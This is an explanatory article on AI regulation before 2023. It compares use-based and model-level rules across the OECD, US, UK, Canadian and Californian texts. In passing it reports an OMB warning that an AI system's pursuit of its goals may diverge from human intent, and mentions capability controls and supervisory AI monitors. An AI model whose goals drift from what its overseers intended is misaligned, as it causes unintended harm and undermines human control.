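# Regulating AI uses or AI models: the policy default before 2023

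## What it means to regulate a use, a system, a model or a developer

Governments regulate artificial intelligence through laws, official guidance and technical standards that try to control what AI does to people. Before 2023 nearly all of this regulation concerned applications, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or recognises faces. Almost no government attached legal duties to training or releasing an AI model. In 2023, some months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, researchers, companies and legislators began to propose rules for the most advanced models, and a few of them wanted developers to hold a licence.

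Under use-based regulation, the older approach, duties arise from what somebody uses an AI system for, such as hiring or lending. Under model-level regulation, they arise from a property of the model itself, such as what it can do or how much computing power was used to train it. What triggers a duty is a separate question from who owes it. A common summary of the years before 2023, that governments regulated deployers (the organisations that put a system to work) and left developers (the organisations that build it) alone, conflates the two questions and is only partly true. The best-known texts of the period, from the OECD, the White House and the US standards agency NIST, were non-binding, so strictly speaking they regulated nobody, and all three addressed developers as well as deployers.

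### From a trained model to a hiring decision

A model is the part of an AI product that comes out of training. For the neural networks that now dominate the field, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining the model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus the architecture (the exact computation that uses those numbers to turn an input into an output). A system is one or more models together with an interface to the outside world and whatever configuration joins the parts. Under these definitions, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot and any database the chatbot consults while answering belong to the system, not the model.

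The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and connections to other software. The report also divides the work into stages. Developers collect and clean data, then pre-train the model on it, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The model is then integrated into a system and deployed, and monitoring and updates continue for as long as the system runs. One company may do all of this, but often several share the work, as when a firm builds a customer service chatbot on another firm's AI.

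A use exists in the full sense only at deployment, when a particular organisation applies the system to particular people. Article 3 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), in the European Commission's text, defines the parties involved. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for private hobby use. A company that builds a system around a model, its own or somebody else's, is a "downstream provider". The definitions also cover AI agents, which plan and act through software tools. According to the European Commission, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it has some form of interface.

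Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese criminal case that depended on this boundary between a model and a system. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a subscription chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on a third party's language model, and they argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in that model and that their app merely exposed it. The court instead examined the developers' own changes to the standing instructions, their safety settings and their design of the conversations, and it found the fault in the system. The defence would have been much stronger if every app built on that model had produced the same content regardless of what its developers did.

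In a more ordinary case, a firm screens job applicants with software it bought from a vendor, and the vendor built that software on another company's general language model.

- The model company trained the language model and sells access to it. It may have no idea that anyone screens applicants with it.
- The vendor wrote the instructions that tell the model to score each application against a job description, added an upload page and a ranked list, and sells the package as a hiring tool.
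- The employer supplies the job description and the applications, picks a cut-off score and decides whom to interview.

Suppose the tool scores older applicants too low. The cause might be the model's training text, the vendor's instructions, a job description that rewards recent graduation, or all three. The model company could examine its training data but knows nothing about the job, the employer knows the job but cannot inspect the model, and the vendor has a partial view of both. The rejected applicant will usually have dealt only with the employer.

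### Trigger, duty-bearer and strength

Any rule for this chain has to specify what triggers a duty, who bears it and how strong it is. These can vary almost independently, and a lot of confusion in AI policy comes from inferring one from another.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish three triggers for regulation. The first is a use of AI, such as in hiring. The second is a property of a model. The one most often proposed is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer acquires duties. The third is a characteristic of a company. Their sample clause would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, broadly capable AI. They point out that American law already regulates many financial firms by characteristics such as size, while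 it regulates medicines drug by drug.

EU product law works a little differently from all of these. Its duties apply when a product is put on the market, and how strict they are depends on the product's intended purpose, the use that the provider declares in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This is still use-based regulation, since the law treats a hiring tool and a spam filter differently based on what they are for. But the duties arise before any employer has screened anyone, and they fall first on the seller.

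The trigger does not settle who bears the duty. A rule about hiring could require the employer to tell applicants about the software, the vendor to test the scores for bias, the model company to give the vendor the documentation needed for those tests, or all three. To choose well, a legislature has to ask who knows enough to prevent the harm and who has the power to change something.

Regulation varies in strength. The lightest form is soft law, which consists of principles, guidance and voluntary standards with no legal penalty behind them. Stronger forms include duties to register or disclose, then duties to test a product or submit it to an outside audit, then approval of each product before sale. Full licensing forbids an activity, such as training a large model, until an authority permits it. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, Toner and Fist reported on workshops about early proposals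 to regulate the most advanced models, where participants discussed nearly this whole range for the same group of developers. Toner and Fist concluded that registration and reporting to the government were feasible immediately, but that mandatory safety assessments were not yet feasible because there was no agreed set of tests. They found that licences for training faced similar problems, including immature practices, regulators' lack of expertise, and the risk that a heavy burden would push developers to build in ways that avoided the rules.

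A use-based rule can bind developers, and it can do so by statute as well as through guidance. One example is the Texas bill HB 1709, which legislators were considering until mid-March 2025. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill would have applied when an AI system played a part in decisions that materially affected a consumer's access to things like jobs, loans, insurance, healthcare or schooling. Developers, distributors and businesses using the system, small businesses excepted, would all have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments.

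The Texas bill was also burdensome. It treated any small step with a material effect on the outcome as a decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might therefore have needed an impact assessment to post a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees it. They are critics of this kind of law, and they concede that judges might have rejected that reading as absurd, but an employer could not have been sure of that in advance.

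California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A later amendment added that the computation must have cost at least $100 million. The trigger was at the level of the model, so coverage did not depend on how anyone used it. Developers would have had to submit safety plans explaining how they would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have owed a duty of reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sued for damages. A developer that met these obligations could have trained and released its model without a permit. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

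An argument against licences is therefore not by itself an argument against model-level rules. Use-based rules can also involve licensing, as would a law that barred employers from screening applicants with software until a labour inspectorate had approved the practice. One statute can also combine several triggers. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of high-risk systems, which are classified mostly by intended purpose, and separate duties on providers of general-purpose models.

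### How one model came to serve many uses

For most of the 2010s, it made little practical difference whether a rule applied to a model or to its use. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence by a panel of seventeen academics and industry researchers, found no sign of a "general purpose" AI. Systems were specialised, and each application took years of focused research and had to be carefully built for its purpose.

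According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), developers of a predictive model start from a task, collect example inputs labelled with the right answers, train the model to reproduce those answers, and check it on examples they held back. A model trained on past job applications and their outcomes is only a hiring model, and moving it to another task usually means building a new one. Rules for hiring software therefore covered both the model and its use, and a regulator could ask for a test of the model with some confidence about what the test should measure.

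Language researchers gradually made models less specific to a single task. By 2018 they were pre-training models on large amounts of general text and then adapting them to particular tasks, which is known as fine-tuning. The pre-trained model was general, but each task still needed its own dataset, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and reported tests of it on more than two dozen datasets without any fine-tuning, so its parameters stayed fixed. For each task the model got an instruction in plain language, sometimes with one worked example and sometimes with as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100.

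On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 out of 100 from the instruction alone and 85.0 with examples. An earlier and much smaller model had scored 55 in the same style of test. GPT-3 did poorly on some reading comprehension sets and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and models fine-tuned for a single task still held most of the records. The procedure matters more for regulation than the scores do, because whoever wrote the instructions now chose the task, which had previously been set in training. That person might work for a different company from the developer and might change the task at any time.

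In the hiring example, this is what added the third party, the model company. In 2016, a vendor would most likely have trained its own model on hiring data and been responsible for all of it, whereas today it can rent a model that nobody built for hiring. The model company has no single intended purpose to declare, which makes its model hard to classify under any law that sorts products by declared purpose.

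People who agree on these facts have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models coined the term "foundation model" for such widely adaptable models in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), and warned that every product adapted from one inherits its defects. If so, correcting a flaw once in the language model looks better than correcting it separately in hundreds of hiring tools. Wang, Barocas and colleagues reply, in effect, that the same model also writes children's stories, drafts legal documents and helps programmers, and that these uses have no common harm for a rule to target. They share the model's technical features, such as its size and training compute, but those are poor proxies for harms such as discrimination in hiring or a leaked client file. Both points hold for age bias in the hiring tool. The bias may well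 come from the model, but only someone who knows the job and the applicants can tell how much damage it does.

Official language was slow to reflect the change. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in government, standards and academic sources, but only 43 of "AI model", many of which defined a model only by its place inside a system. They attribute the imbalance to the fact that people who write about governing AI have long thought in terms of systems.

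## What the main frameworks said before 2023

Between May 2019 and January 2023, the OECD, three offices of the US government, the United Kingdom and Canada published six texts on governing AI that people still cite as the regulation of that period. The OECD's principles, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework were soft law. A memo from the US budget office and a British policy paper set out how regulators should approach AI. Canada's text was a bill that included fines, but Parliament never passed it. The European Union was also negotiating its AI Act, which was still a draft at the end of 2022.

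### Advice to everyone who builds or uses AI

In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first AI standard agreed between governments. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it. OECD Recommendations are not law, but the OECD describes them as political commitments and expects adhering governments to do their best to implement them.

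Much of the OECD text is addressed to companies and other organisations rather than governments. It sets out five principles, covering inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability, and calls on all "AI actors" to put them into practice. AI actors are those who play an active role in the lifecycle of an AI system, including those who "deploy or operate AI". The definition covers model builders as well as deployers, because the lifecycle starts well before deployment, with a phase called "design, data and models" that includes planning, data collection and model building.

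The OECD asks actors to manage risks systematically through every phase of the lifecycle, to a degree that depends on their role, the context and their ability to act. In the hiring example, the company that trained the language model could look for age bias in its training data and the employer could review its own cut-off score, and neither would have to do the other's job. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the text has no rule for deciding what a given company was able to do, and a rejected applicant could not enforce it against the model company, the vendor or the employer.

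The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) carries even less official weight. The office spent a year gathering views from the public, industry and researchers. In a page of disclaimers at the start, it states that the Blueprint is non-binding, is not US government policy, and creates no legally enforceable rights. The five principles cover safe and effective systems, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The office based the scope on tools that had already harmed people in hospitals, workplaces and courts.

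To fall within that scope, something must be an automated system and have the potential to meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. "Automated system" covers nearly any software or process that uses computation to make or assist a decision, whether or not it counts as AI, and excludes only passive infrastructure such as web hosting. Coverage therefore depends mostly on a system's potential effects and very little on its technology. A simple points formula that ranks families for public housing is covered, while a superb chess program is not. The office explained that technical definitions change with the speed of innovation and that less sophisticated tools can cause the same harms.

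The Blueprint nevertheless covers much of how a system is built. Several of its principles address "designers, developers, and deployers" by name. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted extensive testing before deployment, under conditions as close as possible to the real ones and with attention to the people who would operate the system. The system should do at least as well as the existing procedure, which is often a human one. A deployment that differs materially from the last one may need new tests, and testing may lead to a decision not to deploy. Independent evaluators, including journalists and outside auditors, should get access to the system. For the vendor of the hiring tool, this would mean testing it with real recruiters before the first sale, comparing the results with how those recruiters had managed without it, and probably testing again when a hospital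 bought a product first tried at a bank.

The office held up as an example a binding law that Idaho passed in 2019 on the tools that help courts assess defendants before trial. Nobody may use such a tool in the state until it has been shown to be free of bias against legally protected groups. All records used to build it must be open to public inspection, and a party in a criminal case cannot cite trade secrets to block a request for evidence. The law shows how far a use-based rule can reach, because it applies when Idaho's courts use a tool, yet much of the burden falls on whoever built it.

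NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a more practical document, written for managers and engineers. Congress directed NIST to produce it, and drafting took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations, according to the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. It came out about two months after ChatGPT, but most of its substance is older. NIST released a concept paper in December 2021, a first draft in March 2022, and the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) on 18 August 2022.

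The framework is voluntary and offers help to organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. It sorts their work into four functions, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. A hiring vendor that followed it would go through something like this:

- Under "govern", executives take responsibility for decisions about risk, and the company writes down who does what.
- Under "map", staff document the tool's intended purpose, the people it may affect and how much risk the company will tolerate. They then make a first decision about whether to go ahead at all.
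- Under "measure", they test accuracy, safety, fairness and other properties in conditions similar to those of actual use.
- Under "manage", they rank the risks and respond to them, and they keep a way to switch the tool off if it behaves inconsistently with its purpose.

NIST describes the framework as "use-case agnostic", meaning that the same procedure is meant to work in any sector. The results still depend on the use, because the framework does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, and NIST calls the acceptable level "highly contextual and application and use-case specific". A bank and a games studio could apply the same four functions to the same language model and properly reach different conclusions. An organisation follows any limit that law or professional guidelines already set, and sets a reasonable one itself where none exists.

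All three texts covered developers. The OECD counted model builders among its actors, the White House named developers explicitly, and NIST wrote for organisations that develop AI as well as those that use it. But how much developers were expected to do depended mostly on what the system would be used for, so the common claim that governments left developers alone is true only in that narrower sense.

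### Instructions to regulators

In November 2020, near the end of the first Trump administration, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, usually known by its number, M-21-06, to the heads of all federal departments and agencies. OMB is part of the US president's executive office, and one of its branches reviews significant draft regulations before agencies issue them. The memo set out how agencies should approach rules for AI built and used outside the federal government, but it put no duty on any company.

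OMB mainly told agencies to show restraint. They were to consider a new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and OMB reminded them that they could choose not to regulate. They "must avoid a precautionary approach" that held AI to an impossibly high standard. They were also to compare an application's risks with the risks of doing without it, and if the application reduced risk, the relevant rules should presumably permit it. Under this test, a hiring tool with some age bias might be permitted if the recruiters it replaced had been more biased.

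OMB also opposed what it called rigid, design-based regulation, which prescribes an application's technical specifications. It expected AI to change too fast for such rules to work and preferred performance standards. For example, a requirement that hiring scores not disadvantage older applicants without justification is a performance standard, while a requirement to use a particular kind of model is a design rule. This preference counts against some model-level rules more than others. A legal cap on training compute would look like a design rule, but a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities would be closer to a performance standard, even though it applies to a model.

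The memo did not address general models because of how it defined its subject. OMB adopted a statutory definition of AI broad enough to include systems designed to think or act like a human, but said it would focus on "narrow" AI, which learns to perform domain-specific or specialised tasks. OpenAI had published its paper on GPT-3 six months earlier. A hiring tool built on GPT-3 would roughly have fitted the memo's description, but GPT-3 itself would not, because its task depended on the instructions it was given.

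OMB gave agencies until May 2021 to submit plans listing their legal powers over AI and any rules they were considering. By then a new administration was in office. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021), posted that August, states only that the department has "no information" in response. This shows that even a White House instruction could produce very little, but one department's answer after a change of president is weak evidence about the rest of the government.

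The British government took a similar approach in a policy paper of July 2022, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. It proposed to regulate AI according to its use and impact in each context, and to leave the details to existing regulators, such as those for data protection, finance and medicines. These regulators would apply six principles, including safety, fairness, transparency and a clear route to redress. The government planned no new statute at first. It asked regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures before stricter ones, and to focus on real risks rather than hypothetical ones. It required that an identifiable person or company be legally liable for what an AI system does, but did not say whether that should be the developer or the deployer. Regulators could decide this differently for a medical scanner and a credit score, and the paper made no one responsible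 for supervising a model used in both.

### A bill with fines behind it

Canada went further than any of these in June 2022, when its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27. The act would have applied mainly to "high-impact systems". Anyone who designed or developed such a system, made it available or managed its operation in the course of interprovincial or international trade would have been responsible for it. They would have had to identify and reduce risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether their measures worked, and notify the minister if the system caused or was likely to cause material harm. Fines could have reached C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. A separate offence, with heavier penalties and possible prison terms, would have covered people who knowingly or recklessly supplied a system likely to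 cause serious harm, if its use then caused that harm.

So developers would have had binding duties but would not have needed a licence to train or release anything. The bill's weak point was that it did not define "high-impact" and left the criteria to later regulations. In principle, the cabinet could have included a model's abilities or size in those criteria, though nothing in the bill as introduced required that. In late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, the responsible minister proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose systems. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

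### Where models came in

All six texts gave models some attention. The OECD's 2019 text lists model building as one step in the first phase of an AI system's lifecycle. It also includes "models" in a list of "AI knowledge", alongside data, code, research and know-how. The OECD encouraged governments to promote mechanisms for sharing this knowledge. The text attributes risks to AI systems and treats a model on its own as a resource to develop and share.

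That lifecycle fits a vendor that trains its own hiring model. It fits less well with the newer arrangement, in which the vendor rents a general language model that another company finished training before the hiring tool was planned. It is debatable whether the model company plays an active role in the lifecycle of a product it doesn't know about. In May 2024 the OECD reworded the model-building phase to read "build model(s) and/or adapt existing model(s) to specific tasks". It also asked AI actors to cooperate, where appropriate, with "suppliers of AI knowledge and AI resources", which should include model companies because the OECD still lists models as AI knowledge. The 2024 changes also addressed misuse, uses outside the intended purpose, and mechanisms to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. An earlier revision, in November 2023, had dropped the requirement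 that humans define a system's objectives and added "content" to the list of outputs, so that generative AI would clearly be covered.

These edits take into account that one firm may build on another's model, but they do not give the model's developer duties of its own that begin when it trains or releases a model.

The Blueprint is similarly hard to apply to general models. Its scope test requires only the *potential* to affect people's rights or access, and a general language model arguably has that potential from the day its developer releases it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted tests that mirror the conditions of deployment, and a developer that sells access to thousands of firms would have to mirror thousands of sets of conditions. The office also wanted a system's data to be relevant and tailored to the task. A hiring model trained on past applications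 could meet that standard, but a model trained on a large part of the internet has no single task to tailor the data to. Its developer would have to rely on the looser option the office allowed, a reasonable expectation that the data would be useful. A vendor building on that model could still do most of what the Blueprint recommends, but it could answer few questions about training data it had never seen.

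NIST came closest to describing the problem. It listed among the difficulties of measuring risk that a developer who releases a pre-trained model may see its risks differently from an organisation that puts the model to a specific use. Deployers may not realise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. NIST also noted that organisations developing a system often lack information about how others may use it. It responded, as the OECD did, by saying that everyone involved shares responsibility for making the system trustworthy and fit for purpose. Both responses have the same weakness, because each party can easily leave a shared responsibility to the others when nobody enforces it. NIST did give downstream firms a concrete task, which was to monitor any pre-trained model they build on as part of regular maintenance.

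In an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software, NIST went further and treated scale itself as a source of risk. It said that failures of large pre-trained models are harder to predict because of their emergent properties (behaviour that appears in a large model without anyone having designed it in). It also acknowledged that guidance published before the framework could not deal with the risks of generative AI. The framework allowed for "profiles", adaptations to a particular setting, including ones that would cover the use of large language models across sectors. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024.

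In a technical appendix to its otherwise deregulatory memo, OMB also warned agencies that when people delegate decisions to AI, the system's pursuit of its defined goals may diverge from what they originally intended and cause unintended harm. It told agencies to match their approach to the degree of risk. For higher-risk applications, they should consider, among other things, what backups and "capability control methods" are available when something goes wrong. OMB thought existing ways of handling risk remained relevant because delegating to people has some of the same dangers, though it allowed that some kinds of AI might place new demands on them. The guidance still had each agency assess risk by application.

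The NIST framework went further, stating that if a system presents unacceptable risks, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. It gave the presence of catastrophic risks as one example. Because the sentence covers development, on its face it applies even to systems that nobody has used yet. Nearly the same sentence appeared in the August 2022 draft, before ChatGPT was released, and commenters from UC Berkeley quoted it and urged NIST to keep it. Researchers at the same university had already raised the subject that June, while NIST was still drafting. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that some AI systems could present risks of catastrophe at the scale of whole societies, and offered guidance on managing them.

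The wording changed slightly between the August draft and the final text in January. In the draft, the advice applied in "some cases" where a system presented "the highest risk". The final text omitted "some" and changed the condition to "unacceptable negative risk levels". This reads as firmer, and a company that followed the framework could hardly call a catastrophic risk acceptable. But the company would decide for itself whether such a risk was present, using measurements that NIST admitted were often unreliable. No regulator would check its reasoning, and it would face no penalty for continuing despite the risk. The advice also appears in a passage about ranking risks "within a given context of use", so it is unclear how it applies to a developer whose model has no particular context yet.

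In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST still listed the revision as in progress. The instructions affect some parts of the 2023 text, such as a whole category on workforce diversity. They do not require changes to the passages on pre-trained models or on halting development, though NIST could alter those as well.

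None of the six texts, including Canada's bill as introduced, imposed a binding duty based on a model's capability or scale. NIST recognised that size could matter and asked developers to stop if the danger became catastrophic, but it had no power to make them. The table compares the texts in date order.

| Text | Legal force | What brings it into play | Who should act | Treatment of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
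| OECD Recommendation, May 2019 | Political commitment by governments | Any AI system | All "AI actors", by role, context and ability to act | A step in building a system; also knowledge to share |
| OMB memo M-21-06, November 2020 | Instruction to federal agencies | Possible regulation of "narrow" AI applications outside the federal government | Regulators | General models outside its focus; warns of goals that diverge from human intent |
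| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, June 2022 | Bill with fines, never passed | Mainly "high-impact" systems, with criteria left to regulations | Designers, developers, suppliers and operators | No separate duties as introduced |
| UK policy paper, July 2022 | Policy proposal without a new statute | Use and impact in a particular context | Existing regulators | No separate duties |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Blueprint, October 2022 | White paper, not government policy | Automated systems that could meaningfully affect rights, opportunities or access | Designers, developers and deployers | Tests and data standards tied to a deployment or task |
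| NIST framework, January 2023 | Voluntary guidance | An organisation's choice to adopt it | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | Pre-trained models and their scale named as sources of risk |

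## The case for regulating applications through existing law

Most of the reasoning behind these frameworks predated them. In 2016 and 2017 a Stanford study panel, the Obama White House, a free-market research centre and several trade and professional bodies argued that governments should adapt their existing laws on cars, aircraft, medicines and credit rather than write one law for AI as a whole. They thought that AI was too varied to define, that sector regulators understood the harms best, that broad rules would delay benefits, and that rules for one technique would go out of date. Many of them also expected AI to stay specialised for decades, and some of these arguments depend on that forecast much more than others.

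Much of the material comes from one consultation. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) co-hosted five workshops between May and July 2016 and invited written comments from the public. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published that October by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments, drew on the results.

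### No single thing to regulate

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) made the best-known version of the argument from definition. Its panel concluded in *Policy and Legal Considerations (Annotated)* that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", because AI "isn't any one thing" and so has no clear definition, and because the risks are very different in different domains. The panel expected that, over time, various industries would need their own rules for software that uses AI.

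A statute has to specify what it covers, and AI is hard to define. The National Science and Technology Council noted that AI researchers developed many techniques that people now call "big data", and that people may stop regarding a problem as AI once its solution is routine. A definition drafted in one decade could therefore cover the wrong software in the next. Even a perfect definition would cover applications with very different risks, such as a route planner, a loan model and a surgical robot. A mistake by the route planner delays someone by ten minutes, while a mistake by the robot could kill a patient, so any single duty strict enough for the robot would be absurd for the route planner.

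Critics of this approach could cite the panel itself, which described a "growing disconnect" between governments' context-by-context handling of AI and the themes that AI technologies share across industries, such as privacy. A lender's model and a model that predicts reoffending for a parole board can both infer race from postcodes, even without data on race, and the officials who supervise the lender have no particular reason to talk to those who supervise the prisons. The panel admitted that new institutions with expertise across many contexts could be tempting. One of its members, the law professor Ryan Calo, had proposed a federal robotics commission in 2014. The panel ruled out general regulation, but it wanted the government to have enough expertise to scrutinise industry's standards and write rules where necessary.

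Vague boundaries also cause trouble for rules about applications. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist who had sat on the AI100 panel, quoted its verdict with approval in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2017). They did want limits on one application, autonomous weapons, but found the line between permitted and forbidden weapons "exceedingly difficult to draw" because any software that uses algorithms has some autonomy. They therefore distinguished weapons that need a human command, weapons that a human can override, and weapons that operate with no human input, and suggested that nations explore a ban on at least the last group.

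A legislature could treat AI the same way, by regulating only a part of it that has a definable feature. The panel's argument against a law on all AI is strong, but it applies much less to a law this narrow. In 2016 there was no obvious candidate for such a law, because the panel knew of no general-purpose system.

### Regulators who already know the harm

A road safety agency that has studied crashes for decades knows how they happen, how to count them and how to get a dangerous car off the road. It could probably hire some AI specialists more easily than a new AI agency could learn about crashes, drug side effects and credit scoring all at once. Existing law already covers many uses of AI. US credit law, for example, requires a lender to give reasons for refusing a loan, whether a clerk or a model assessed the application.

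The National Science and Technology Council advised officials that when a risk fell within an existing regime, they should start by asking whether the existing rules already dealt with it or needed adapting. They were to consider the risks that AI reduced as well as those it added. The council also told agencies to bring in technical experts at a senior level, so it did not assume that knowledge of the harm was enough.

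Its worked example was transport, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates drones and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars. An FAA rule that took effect in August 2016 allowed widespread commercial drone flights for the first time. The drone had to weigh less than 55 pounds, stay at or below 400 feet, fly in daylight, keep away from people below and remain within sight of a licensed operator. The FAA planned to relax these limits as it learned from experience how to do so safely.

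In September 2016, the Department of Transportation issued a policy on self-driving cars that included a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for the states. It also covered how far NHTSA could go under its current powers, for instance by exempting unusual designs from some rules so that companies could test them, and which new powers it might need. As AI100 noted, NHTSA had already decided that a self-driving system could count as the "driver" of a car.

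This is good evidence that a capable agency can adapt when the harm is familiar. But the council acknowledged that the agencies could measure little. Commercial airlines had ways of sharing incident data across the industry, but carmakers had nothing comparable, and reporting of traffic safety data was patchy except for fatal accidents. Fatal accidents alone are also too rare to be a very useful test. American drivers have roughly one every 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet that was exactly as dangerous would have a chance of about e^(−*m*/100,000,000) of covering *m* miles without one. A clean record is reasonable proof that the fleet is safer only when this chance is below 5%, which takes about 300 million miles.

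X, the research laboratory of Google's parent company, told the consultation that its self-driving cars had covered 1.7 million miles in seven years. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 98% chance of covering that distance without a death. So NHTSA knew exactly which harm to look for, but the cars had not yet driven far enough for it to detect that harm from deaths. The council sensibly recommended that the Department of Transportation work with industry to share more safety data.

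Sector regulators also vary in how much they can do. The council compared the National Institutes of Health, which had more than $30 billion a year for research and development, with the Department of Labor, which had $14 million. It used the comparison to explain why some departments could hardly explore AI for their own work, but a labour agency would face the same shortage if it had to examine a hiring tool. Some applications do not clearly belong to any regulator. AI100 imagined a company that builds a machine able to remove an appendix by itself. A human surgeon needs a licence to do that, and the panel could not tell who would have to pass the medical boards for the machine.

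Regulation through existing law can be strict. Under the drone rule, flights outside its conditions remained forbidden without FAA permission, and medicines need approval before sale. The American College of Radiology told the consultation that safety standards for AI in medical imaging could rest on a mixture of government oversight and certification of algorithms by professional associations, which would be close to a licence for that one use.

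### The cost of delay

Etzioni and Etzioni's most important objection to broad rules was that they would hold back beneficial uses of AI. AI was already helping doctors to detect cancer and reducing the risk of aircraft collisions. In one study, a robot stitched a cut intestine better than human surgeons did, although surgeons stepped in during 40% of its trials. Such uses would suffer if governments slowed AI research to guard against the "singularity", a hypothetical point after which machines far exceed human abilities. The Etzionis thought the singularity too speculative to justify holding back AI "across the board".

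They did not oppose all regulation. They thought a pause on autonomous weapons was sensible, and they wanted engineers to develop separate AI systems to supervise the ones doing the work. If a driverless car learned from other drivers to break the speed limit, for example, the supervising system would stop it.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, took a much harder line. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer and Castillo 2016), a submission to the consultation, has the same title as the White House report. It argued for "permissionless innovation", under which people may try out new technologies and business models by default. The government intervenes beforehand only if somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and it deals with other problems if they appear. Thierer and Castillo contrasted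 this with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that their invention is harmless. They classed proposals to certify AI systems as precautionary, including the legal scholar Matthew Scherer's plan for a federal agency.

Thierer and Castillo argued that regulators cannot predict which uses of a new technology will be harmful or valuable. If regulators require approval in advance, they stop some of the experiments that would have shown which are which, including some that might have produced a remedy for the harm they fear. Because AI covers so many things, a rule for a risky application may also hold up a harmless one. Thierer and Castillo pointed to the internet, which the United States had regulated lightly since the early 1990s.

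They also cited an estimate that AI would add between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion to the economy over ten years. Consultants had produced it for Facebook by extrapolating from broadband, mobile phones and industrial robots. The estimate is little help in judging how much any particular rule would reduce that gain.

A year later, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) applied the principle to discrimination. The White House had proposed "equal opportunity by design", meaning that developers should guard against discrimination from the start of engineering. Thierer and colleagues feared that this would give regulators enormous control over how people write and test code. They therefore objected to strict rules for hiring or lending software as well as to general AI laws. Someone could accept everything the AI100 panel wrote and still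 reject Mercatus's objection to such rules.

Permissionless innovation works well when harms start small, come to light quickly and can be put right. Age bias in a hiring tool only partly meets these conditions. The vendor can correct the tool and a court can award compensation, but most rejected applicants will never find out why they failed. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, raised a more serious problem in his response to the consultation. He saw the failures of specialised systems as a warning, and thought that a system with general abilities could do irreversible damage, up to human extinction. Most of his response was about people who might deliberately build malicious AI, and it did not propose licences.

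Mercatus allowed an exception for a compelling case of serious harm. But it is hard to see how anyone would make that case before release if developers don't have to test their systems. Andrew Olney of the University of Memphis suggested to the consultation that an AI system able to hurt people should have to go through a verifiable process to show it would do minimal harm, and he wondered whether this might require something like clinical trials. Without such a process, much of the evidence has to come from people who have already been exposed to the system.

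IBM offered a milder version in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper its policy staff published in January 2020. The company proposed that duties should grow with the risk of each use. A business that supplied or owned an AI system would first assess its potential for harm, considering its purpose, its users, how much they would rely on it and how much it did automatically. Riskier uses would need a fuller assessment with records that an auditor could check. IBM also wanted companies to put a senior person in charge of AI ethics, tell people when they were dealing with AI, explain its outputs and test it for bias.

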